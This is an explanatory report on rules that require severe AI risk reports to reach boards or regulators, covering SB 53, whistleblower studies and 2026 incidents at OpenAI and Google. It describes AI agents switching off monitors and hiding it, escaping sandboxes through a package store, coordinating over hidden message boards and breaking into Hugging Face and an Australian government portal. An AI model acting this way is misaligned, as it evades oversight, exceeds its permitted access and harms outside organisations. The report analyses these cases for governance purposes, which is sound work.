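# Mandatory escalation of severe AI risk reports, and rules against suppressing them

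## What an escalation rule is and how a report gets stopped

An escalation rule requires a report that meets a stated test to go to a named higher body, such as a company's board or a regulator, within a stated time. Securities, chemical and money-laundering law already contain such rules, but for artificial intelligence (AI) they are new and patchy. A severe-risk report is a statement by someone inside an AI company, or working for it, that they believe a model or practice could cause very large harm or has nearly done so. Where no escalation rule applies, executives have management discretion, which is the freedom to decide what the report means, what to do about it and whom to tell. Managers at OpenAI and Google made these decisions in 2026.

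Outsiders depend on these reports because developers know far more about their models than anyone else. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that policymakers who don't know how a technology works and where it fails cannot even choose sensible aims for regulating it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models, a wider class of models that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can then serve many different applications. Kolt and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could also pose severe risks to public safety. A board of directors is the group, usually chosen by shareholders, that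 oversees a company's executives and can dismiss the chief executive. A board committee is a smaller group of directors that handles one subject for the board, such as audit or safety. A regulator is a public authority with legal powers over an industry, such as the power to demand documents or impose fines.

### An invented report

In this fictional case, an AI company plans to launch a frontier model on the 20th. Its engineers already use the model as a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with little supervision. On the 6th, an evaluator, who tests models for dangerous behaviour, finds a forty-minute gap in the logs of an overnight task. The program that monitors the model's actions had been slowing the task down. The model switched the monitor off, finished the work, switched the monitor back on and did not mention this in its summary. The code was fine, no data left the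 company and nobody was harmed. The evaluator repeats the task twenty times and sees the same behaviour in three runs. On the 9th, she sends her team lead a two-page report rating the finding severe.

Four managers stand between her and the board: the team lead, the head of evaluations, the head of research and the chief executive. The team lead thinks three runs in twenty is weak evidence. He also knows that the head of research has promised customers the launch date. He asks the evaluator for more runs and tells nobody else. The launch goes ahead on the 20th, and on the 27th he forwards her two-page report.

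The setting is realistic. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three hazard analysis methods to the same situation, a coding agent working inside a frontier company. It treats loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The invented company was unable to audit the changes for forty minutes but kept the other three abilities.

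The evaluator's two pages are a severe-risk report, not an incident report, which a company sends to an authority to give notice that something specific has already happened. Whether the invented company owes anyone such a notice depends on how the law defines an incident. As Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has occurred, and here there was none. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, lists four kinds of reportable event, one of which requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The forty-minute gap might qualify, but the people at the company who would have to decide that have never seen the two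 pages. By holding back the severe-risk report, the team lead has probably also prevented any incident report from being filed.

The event was a near miss, which *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines as an unplanned and unacceptable event that causes no loss but could have caused one under different conditions. Sidhu and colleagues point out that older high-risk industries routinely record near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

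A duty to pass a report on is also much narrower than a duty to act on it. If the team lead had sent the two pages to the board on the 9th, he would have done everything an escalation rule requires, and the board could still have read them and launched anyway. A company can also act on a finding without any apparent duty to escalate it. In March 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing the systems that the AI developer Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found a bug that left some agent activity unmonitored, and that Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. METR's public account describes no formal process that would have applied if Anthropic had refused. The quick fix is weak evidence of what a company would do with a finding that threatened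 a launch.

### The parts of an escalation rule

A complete rule has seven parts. The right-hand column gives a version that would have caught the invented report.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which reports the rule covers | Any case of a model switching off or evading monitoring, with or without harm |
| Person bound | Who must pass the report on | The evaluator and every manager who receives the report |
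| Recipient | Who must get it | The board's safety committee |
| Time limit | By when | 72 hours after the evaluator first sends it |
| Second route | How else it can arrive | The evaluator may write directly to the committee's chair |
| Record | Who knew what, and when | A dated copy of the original text, which no manager can edit |
| Sanction | What a breach costs | Discipline for a manager who holds the report back, and a fine for the company |

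Under this rule the committee would have had the two pages by the 12th, eight days before the launch.

The trigger is probably the hardest part of an escalation rule to write. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for escalating AI incidents and tests them on ten cases. It also compares them with existing law and finds that most legal triggers require confirmed harm. That requirement suits factory fires better than AI, because an AI developer may see a dangerous event, such as a model helping someone with a weapon, but never see the harm, which happens elsewhere. The only trigger the paper found that works without confirmed harm was SB 53's clause on deceiving the developer. The paper's proposed solution follows the World Health Organization, whose rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. A few AI events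 would likewise require immediate escalation: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and loss of the developer's control.

A further criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness other systems may share. In the trial, it caught an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, which had caused little harm but could have caused much more. The criteria excluded an alleged ricin plot and a case labelled as the failed escalation of a credible warning. Their purpose partly explains these exclusions, since they are meant to identify incidents that need an international response. A company's board should hear about many incidents that foreign governments don't need to know about, so a trigger written for one recipient may serve another badly.

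Charnock and colleagues set out four options for reporting a finding: having no formal process, or sending it to a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent oversight body such as the board, or a government body. They are writing about outside evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's, but the same choice arises when an employee makes a report. Reporting to a senior employee is the easiest option to arrange, but that person may have reasons to play down a difficult finding or may lack the standing to make others act on it. An oversight body helps only if it is independent and can compel action. Government has powers that no insider has, but companies may be less willing to let evaluators in if government could become involved. Charnock and colleagues favour going to the senior employee first, to the oversight body for serious or unresolved matters, and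 to government in exceptional cases. They leave open what should move a finding from one stage to the next.

### Forms of suppression

Suppression means stopping, delaying, downgrading or rewriting a report, or deterring its author, so that it does not reach those who should act. In the invented company it could take any of these forms:

- Stopping: the head of evaluations closes the file and tells no one.
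- Delaying: the team lead sits on the two pages until the model is on sale.
- Downgrading: the head of research changes the rating from severe to moderate, knowing that only severe findings go to the board.
- Rewriting: "the model switched off its monitor" becomes "we observed a gap in logging".
- Deterring the author: the team lead remarks that people who hold up launches do not get promoted, and the next time the evaluator finds something she keeps it to herself.

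The last form is the hardest to detect because it leaves no report. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found retaliation in 57 to 67% of the cases they studied, and fear of it in at least 43%. Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% had gone outside it by their last attempt. The sample is small and comes from lists of famous whistleblowers, so it leaves out people whose first internal report worked and people who never spoke up. The percentages are therefore unreliable estimates for the average workplace, but the shift from internal to external reporting matches other research that Beri and Baker cite.

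Suppressing a report is different from honestly judging it to be wrong, but the two can be hard to tell apart, as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets, past rubber seals called O-rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that as the joint problems grew, NASA "minimized them in management briefings and reports", which looks like downgrading. On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned NASA managers by telephone about the effect of cold on the seals. Two of the managers on the call understood the warning differently. Judson Lovingood heard a recommendation to delay and thought that the shuttle programme manager, one level up, should know. Stanley Reinartz heard only questions that needed looking into, and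 later confirmed to the Commission that he had decided not to pass the matter up.

*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of *Power to Explore*, a later history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, rejects the idea that managers there hid what they knew. According to the chapter, they had studied the joints for years, concluded that the joints were safe and told their superiors so. One of the engineers who had criticised the design told investigators that communication at Marshall was very good. The chapter relies on the managers' own testimony, so it should be read with some caution. But if the chapter is right, the warning stopped one level short without anyone meaning to suppress it.

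A manager who honestly thinks a report is wrong can write down why and send both documents up. If he withholds the report instead, nobody above him can check his judgement, and an outsider can rarely prove his motive. This is an argument for basing the rule on whether the original text reached the named recipient on time, not on his motive. The drawback is that such a rule also penalises a manager who honestly withheld a mistaken report.

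### Why a second route matters

A second route is a way for a report to reach the board or a regulator without passing through the author's managers. Some arithmetic with hypothetical numbers shows what it can add.

Suppose each of the four managers passes on 80% of the serious reports that reach him or her. A report gets to the board only if all four pass it on, and the chance of that is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41.

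So 59% of serious reports never arrive, although each manager lets most of them through. Now let the evaluator also write directly to a board member, and suppose that this works half the time, independently of what the managers do. It rescues half of the reports they stopped:

0.41 + (0.59 × 0.5) = 0.70, roughly.

If the company instead halved every manager's failure rate, by training them to pass on 90% of serious reports, 66% would get through. That is slightly fewer than with a second route that works only half the time.

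This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two routes fail independently. The second route raises the total only when it delivers reports that the managers stopped. If the launch pressure that silenced the managers also makes the evaluator afraid to write, or the board member reluctant to read, the second route might work for only 20% of those reports, and the total would fall to 53%. It could still work for half of all reports, but most of those would be reports that the managers also passed on.

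Something like this happened at NASA. Responsibility for a launch ran through four levels, with contractors at the bottom. A manager at the third level had waived a formal launch constraint on the boosters six times in a row, and the Presidential Commission found that senior officials at the two levels above him did not know of the constraint or the waivers. NASA also had other reporting paths, which the commission called independent. A task force of engineers had recorded growing concern about the joints, but it did not report to the second level. Every pre-launch review also covered problems from earlier flights, but the material that reached the top level for Challenger's last flight did not mention the O-rings. An additional path adds little if its material comes from people who already think the problem is minor.

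In aviation, the body that receives reports is more independent. Bommasani and colleagues describe the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of safety incidents. NASA runs it for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, so reports go first to a body outside both the regulator and the reporter's employer.

### Rules or discretion

The case for rules starts with the incentives to stay silent. A late launch would have hurt the team lead immediately and personally, while the harm from silence was uncertain and would have fallen mostly on other people. Companies have similar incentives. Kolt and colleagues list damage to reputation and exposure to lawsuits among the reasons developers may not want to report. Near misses are especially easy to leave out. Charnock and colleagues expect pressure to omit them from published summaries because no actual harm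 occurred, even when they reveal an important weakness.

Defenders of discretion reply that most alarms are wrong and that managers have the context to tell which. The monitor in the invented case, for example, might have been a test copy that nobody relied on. Open channels can also attract many reports. Beri and Baker note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 whistleblowers. Comparing those figures overstates the share of useless tips, because a reward depends on a penalty and a sound tip may never lead to one. Sifting the tips still takes work, and Sidhu and colleagues expect that work to grow for AI companies as automatic monitors produce more alerts. Bommasani and colleagues warn that over-broad reporting criteria in other fields "risk drowning signal in noise". Kolt and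 colleagues worry that a legal duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously. Those developers could then miss problems that would otherwise have been reported and escalated.

These objections are much stronger against a duty to act on a report than against a duty to pass it on. A false alarm that reaches a board committee takes its members some time to read, but they remain free to do nothing. How much they have to read depends on what triggers escalation. Bommasani and colleagues would start with a tightly defined set of harms and widen it with experience, whereas Gomez and colleagues show how much is missed when a trigger requires harm to have occurred. A reasonable compromise is a short list of events that must always be escalated, whether or not they have caused harm. Such a list would have covered the evaluator's two pages and produced few false alarms,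 but it would miss any danger that nobody had thought to include.

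## OpenAI and Google in 2026: managers decided whom to tell

In the invented case, a team lead kept a report from everyone above him. A real warning at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reached top executives, who answered it and carried on with their plans.

### Two employees warn executives

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, *The New York Times* reported on 29 September. According to the story, which DT Next republished, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI then added no security measures.

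The warning is fairly well established, because reporters saw messages in which the employees raised the alarm. The claim that nothing changed afterwards has weaker support, since it comes from the employees, whom the newspaper does not name because they had no permission to speak publicly. Unnamed staff also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers brushed them aside or acted too slowly each time. The story does not date the emails or identify the executives who replied. Employees said, however, that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the story discloses.

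OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He added that it had slowed some AI development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In his published reply, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange of emails.

On the known facts, this was a failure of judgement, because people with the authority to act on the warning received it and put the release schedule first. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the company, called for new management in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) and said that the board should be liable if it does nothing. But the newspaper's story does not mention the board, so it is unclear whether any director knew of the emails before July.

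An escalation rule would have settled that. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board could have received the emails and asked how much time better monitoring would take, although it could also have sided with the executives. A rule triggered only by listed dangerous events, such as the theft of a model or the evasion of a monitor, would not have covered these emails, because the employees were complaining about a weak practice before anything had visibly gone wrong. The rule would also have to cover any written warning that an employee rates as severe.

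Security researchers outside OpenAI described a similar reception. In September, Patrick Wardle's team at the non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a bug that could expose a user's entire ChatGPT history on a compromised device. He said the report stalled in OpenAI's official programme for such bugs until he wrote directly to Stuckey and to friends at the company. This second route worked because of whom he knew. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500, but a first response like that may discourage others from reporting.

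### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing new models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents inside sandboxes, isolated computers meant to have no open internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store OpenAI hosted for them. Agents used Artifactory to leave each other messages and to get onto the internet, first in training runs and then in these tests.

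The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives enough dates to reconstruct who knew what.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted a first note asking other agents for a missing file | No recorded response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
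| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, and took Artifactory offline |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and built a new message board | No recorded response |
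| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No recorded response |
| 17 July | | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion that Hugging Face had announced the day before affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | An alert led responders to stop the tests, connect the agents to the attack and tell Hugging Face |
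| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories while looking for ways to pass the tests. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI failed to detect the attack itself for more than a week, but it had detected problems at least twice before then. A team saw the forbidden behaviour in late May, and on 27 June the on-call staff worked out that the agents had a message board and were using Artifactory to move through the network. The decision to let that run continue was an error of judgement, at least in hindsight. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) quotes the company's concession that some early signals "could have triggered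 an earlier response".

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or what communication between the agents might mean. By then a team had known of such activity for about forty days, and on-call responders had known for eight. The leaders treated the incident as a break-in to one piece of software. They repaired the software, told its maker about the flaw and restarted the tests.

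This probably happened partly because the behaviour was no single team's responsibility. The technical report acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the report, the company concluded that alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) had failed as much as security had. The event can look less serious to people who train models because they see an agent leaving notes as a curious way of cheating on a task, and to people who guard networks because they can trace a scan to an approved test.

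A fixed rule at OpenAI could well have changed the outcome if it had required anyone who saw an agent reach the internet from a closed sandbox to tell a named safety officer within 72 hours. The officer would have learned of the late-May sighting by about the end of the month, six weeks before the break-in. If the officer had also had a say in restarting tests, the decision to resume on 7 July could well have been different. The rule would have had to be narrow, because models often find unintended shortcuts in training and a duty to escalate every one would give the officer too many reports to handle. Unauthorised internet access is a more specific event.

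OpenAI's remedies also include better detection. It estimates that the system it now uses to read models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Better detection would help with behaviour that nobody notices, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when the people who answered an alert let the run continue.

Nothing in OpenAI's chronology suggests that anyone deliberately held back the late-May sighting, but the company wrote that chronology itself, and the main independent review did not test this part of it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis concentrates on how the agents collaborated. The late-May sighting, the advice of 27 June and the response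 of 5 July fall outside those dates. It is therefore still unknown whom the first team told, or whether anyone told them to leave the matter alone.

### The Medicare portal

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to search its older records, where it found that a model had entered an Australian government website in June. The model was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When it could not get the figures by permitted means, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no sign that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

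Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November make this the best-documented notification of the year. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to set out the following sequence, in Australian eastern time:

- 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m.: the agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data. It was still 18 June in the United States, which explains why some accounts give that date.
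- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally.
- 10 September, 2.42 a.m.: OpenAI emails Services Australia, at an address where members of the public can send cybersecurity tips.
- 11 September, 2.12 p.m.: the agency's security staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox.
- 15 September: they confirm that the weakness is real.
- 19 September: nine days after the email, the news has reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

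Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had waited to contact the affected organisations because it wanted to find out more about what had happened. He said the company had since learned that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

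The email came 83 days after the break-in. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its model had done. A duty to report can't help with that failure of detection, except by giving a company a reason to look. The remaining 29 days were a delay that someone could have chosen to avoid. In the evidence that Information Age reported, Kwon attributed the reasoning behind the delay to the company, not to a particular manager.

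His explanation is reasonable in principle, since a false or muddled notice wastes the recipient's time, but the extra month did not produce an accurate notice. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. By the end of September, Anews reports, OpenAI was listing credentials among what the model had accessed. An early notice with later corrections would have served Services Australia better.

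It is harder to judge whether the company suppressed anything. Waiting for more facts can be a way to put off bad news, but the company sent the notice before any outsider had found the breach. The choice of address suggests carelessness more than concealment, since a company that wanted to hide the matter could have stayed silent.

Under a fixed 72-hour limit, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. A rule that named the recipient, such as a national cyber security office with staff on duty, would also have avoided the public inbox and probably some of the nine days that the news took to move up through the government. Neither rule could have prevented the break-in, which was almost two months old by then. But the agency could have fixed the weakness sooner, leaving less time for anyone else to find and use it.

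### Google and the Gemini intrusions

Much less is known about the decisions at Google. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's model Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

OpenAI took 29 days to tell the affected agency, and Google took two months to tell the public, so these figures don't show that Google was slower. The table below separates the steps.

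| Episode | When the company knew | Notice to those affected | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | From Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July |
| Services Australia | By 12 August | 10 September | From the prime minister on 24 September |
| Three companies entered by Gemini | Unclear | Unclear | From Google after nearly two months, when a newspaper asked |

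For the Medicare breach, the comparable delay is 43 days from OpenAI's internal record to public disclosure, which came from the government. The gap between the two companies is therefore smaller than it first appears, and its exact size depends on when Google learned of the intrusions. Whether Google told the three companies privately matters even more. If it did so promptly, they could protect themselves, and the two-month delay mainly kept researchers and regulators from learning from the case sooner. If it did not, the delay was much more serious. Fischer and Presta's brief account does not establish when Google learned of the intrusions or whether it told the companies, so the evidence supports a finding of delayed public disclosure but not one of suppression.

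A rule requiring public disclosure within a fixed time would have changed what Google did, because by this account it disclosed nothing publicly until a journalist asked. If Google had already told the affected companies, a rule requiring notice only to them might have changed nothing. A duty on the outside laboratory to notify the companies or a regulator could have given them another way to learn of the intrusions, since the laboratory's staff did not answer to Google's managers. This would have depended on the laboratory knowing of the intrusions and its contract allowing it to speak.

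OpenAI made the fastest disclosure in the table after the victim, Hugging Face, had already announced the intrusion. By then, OpenAI had little to gain by staying quiet. In the two cases where no victim had spoken publicly, disclosure took weeks. Three cases are too few to prove a pattern, but this one is what we would expect given the companies' incentives.

Some experts worry that strict rules would make those incentives worse. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz quotes Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia's business school, who fears that companies will hide weaknesses if reporting them automatically brings punishment or a shutdown. Kwon's evidence supports part of this, since Australia might never have learned of the breach without OpenAI's cooperation. Laseter's colleague Chris Parker compares AI incidents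 to product recalls, where companies need both a reason to come forward and a credible penalty if they don't.

The events of 2026 fit Parker's view better than Laseter's. Fischer and Presta find that no US federal law clearly required companies to report such breakouts, and that no breakout had clearly met the tests in state law, although the EU's AI Office opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Companies in the United States so had much of the freedom that Laseter wants to protect, and they still took weeks to report them. His argument is stronger against punishing companies for what their reports reveal than against punishing them for failing to report.

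### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI had earlier faced a decision about whether to report a user to the police. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. Later that month *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI staff had discussed the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after an automated system flagged conversations that described gun violence. About a dozen employees debated the case, and some urged the company's leaders to contact the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

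OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the account in June 2025 and had considered referring it to the police. It said it had decided that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral at the time, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the police after the shooting. The newspaper's description of the staff debate relies on people it did not name.

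The employees' concern was about one person's intentions rather than a dangerous model or practice, so it was not a severe-risk report in the sense used so far. But the decision followed the same pattern, in which staff saw a danger, some of them wanted an outside authority to know, and managers made the final decision.

Detection worked in this case, and nobody appears to have kept the concern from the leaders. Any failure was one of judgement under a fixed threshold. Requiring harm to be both credible and imminent excludes many people who write about violence without giving a time or a target. Some of them are dangerous, but most are probably writing fiction or venting anger. A lower threshold would catch more of the dangerous ones, but it would also send the police the private conversations of many harmless people.

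In late February OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for referrals. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company could make one. OpenAI also promised the Canadian police a direct point of contact. It said it would have referred the account under the new criteria, but it is unknown whether the police could then have prevented the killings.

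The case also shows the limits of a threshold that managers apply alone. Employees who disagreed could object inside the company, but according to the newspaper, the leaders' decision was final. One remedy would be to send a case to an independent reviewer whenever the staff assessing it disagree. That rule would have sent this user's account to a reviewer, and it would keep referrals down because OpenAI would not have to report every violent conversation.

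### Changes in practice by December 2026

In its August report, OpenAI promised a new protocol for escalating misaligned behaviour by its models. The company is writing triggers, graded by severity, for events such as attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and evasion of another organisation's security. It also plans to specify who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart, and who coordinates notifying those affected. Another system would automatically stop a test if on-call staff did not answer an alert.

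These triggers would cover what the team saw in late May and what the on-call staff found on 27 June. Neither case involved confirmed harm to an outsider, so the triggers improve on rules that apply only after harm occurs. But the published outline is incomplete as an escalation rule because it sets no time limit, names no recipient above management and gives employees no other way to escalate if their managers disagree. The report describes the board's Safety and Security Committee as an independent overseer of the company's safety practices, but does not require any particular reports to be sent to it.

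OpenAI now also notifies affected outsiders immediately and gives them regular updates, according to Kwon's evidence reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company is reviewing tests as far back as November 2025, and by the time of the hearing it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. This is considerable evidence that its behaviour has changed, although the change came after a public scandal and under scrutiny from several governments. Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which the Australian government was considering.

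One decision suggests that staff warnings carried more weight by the autumn. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. Months earlier, executives had answered a warning about monitoring by pointing to the release schedule. The later decision was still up to management, and executives made it when ignoring their researchers would have been unusually damaging.

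The only new commitment that Fischer and Presta list for Google is the White House accord of 29 September, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits that OpenAI also signed.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's new protocol would cover the two employees' emails. The protocol applies to model behaviour and security signals, but the employees were warning about management's decision to test models without enough monitoring. An employee with the same warning in December 2026 could use OpenAI's internal channels, but nothing in the protocol's published outline would require the executives who received it to tell the board.

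## California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, so an OpenAI employee who repeated the warning about monitoring in December 2026 could at least turn to state law. Under SB 53, some employees' warnings must reach a company's directors, whatever managers think of them. The law provides for warnings within the company to go to its officers, who are its most senior executives, and its directors, and for notices of dangerous events to go to the state government.

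The law applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Large frontier developers, those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, found that in January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers, and only OpenAI a large one. Later training of an existing model also counts toward the threshold, so the list has probably grown since.

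### The route to the board

A large frontier developer must give certain employees a way to report anonymously, inside the company, a breach of SB 53's transparency and reporting rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The employee needs only to believe in good faith that the information shows such a danger or breach.

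The company must then update the person who made the disclosure every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. It must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a disclosure accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person, but must still share it with the others.

This is an escalation rule with a named recipient and a time limit, and no manager can lawfully keep a disclosure made through the channel from the board. But the time limit is long. If a company briefs its directors on 31 March and next on 30 June, a warning filed on 1 April reaches them after 90 days, by which time the employee who filed it has had two monthly updates. The wait could arguably be longer, because the law requires a briefing in each quarter, not every three months. A company that briefed its directors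 on 1 April and again on 30 September would have briefed them once in each of two calendar quarters, but a warning filed on 2 April would have waited 181 days.

In the invented case, the model went on sale eleven days after the evaluator wrote her report. The company could easily have complied fully with the quarterly rule and still not told its directors until long after the launch. Quarterly briefings are a good way for a board to notice patterns in employees' concerns, but urgent warnings need a separate, much shorter deadline.

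The duty also covers only disclosures made through the anonymous channel. The evaluator's report to her team lead would not count, and neither would an email to top executives like the one the two OpenAI employees sent. If those employees had sent the same message through the channel, it would have to go to the directors. The law therefore gives less help to an employee who trusts her manager enough to approach him directly than to one who does not.

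A company also has considerable freedom in how it runs the channel. The exception for accused officers means the company does not have to show them the disclosure, but it still may. The exception does not cover managers below officer level, so a head of research could investigate a complaint about his own launch. LawAI points out that the law requires only a "reasonable" process, and that employees may hesitate to use one run by the company's lawyers or by an executive who could be the subject of a complaint. LawAI also expects companies to be able to work out who wrote many of the anonymous reports, particularly if only a few employees may use the channel. SB 53 does not expressly forbid companies from trying to identify the authors.

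A company that never showed its directors the disclosures would risk little. SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million applies to duties in the part of the act that belongs to California's Business and Professions Code. The duty to inform directors is in the part that belongs to the Labor Code, and the penalty does not appear to cover it. An employee could sue, but the company need not tell her in its monthly updates whether the directors have seen her disclosure, so she might never learn of the breach.

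SB 53 could enforce a stronger rule if a company chose to write one. Each large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company manages catastrophic risk, including its internal governance and its response to critical safety incidents. A breach of the framework can cost up to $1 million. If OpenAI's framework promised that every severe finding would reach the board's safety committee within 72 hours, a manager who held one back would put the company in breach of state law. But the law doesn't require such a promise, and a company could later remove one by publishing the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change.

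### What a company must tell the state

Frontier developers of any size must report four kinds of critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency.

| Kind of incident | Is actual harm required? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights without authorisation | Yes: death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes: harm resulting from it |
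| The developer loses control of a model | Yes: death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it |

The weights rule shows how narrow the list is. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule until it led to someone's injury or death. The Labor Code part of SB 53 uses a slightly wider definition that also counts theft causing property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not widen the company's duty to report.

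A company must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The company can amend the report later, so it has little excuse for waiting until it knows everything, as OpenAI did with Services Australia. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must notify an authority suited to the danger, such as the police, within 24 hours.

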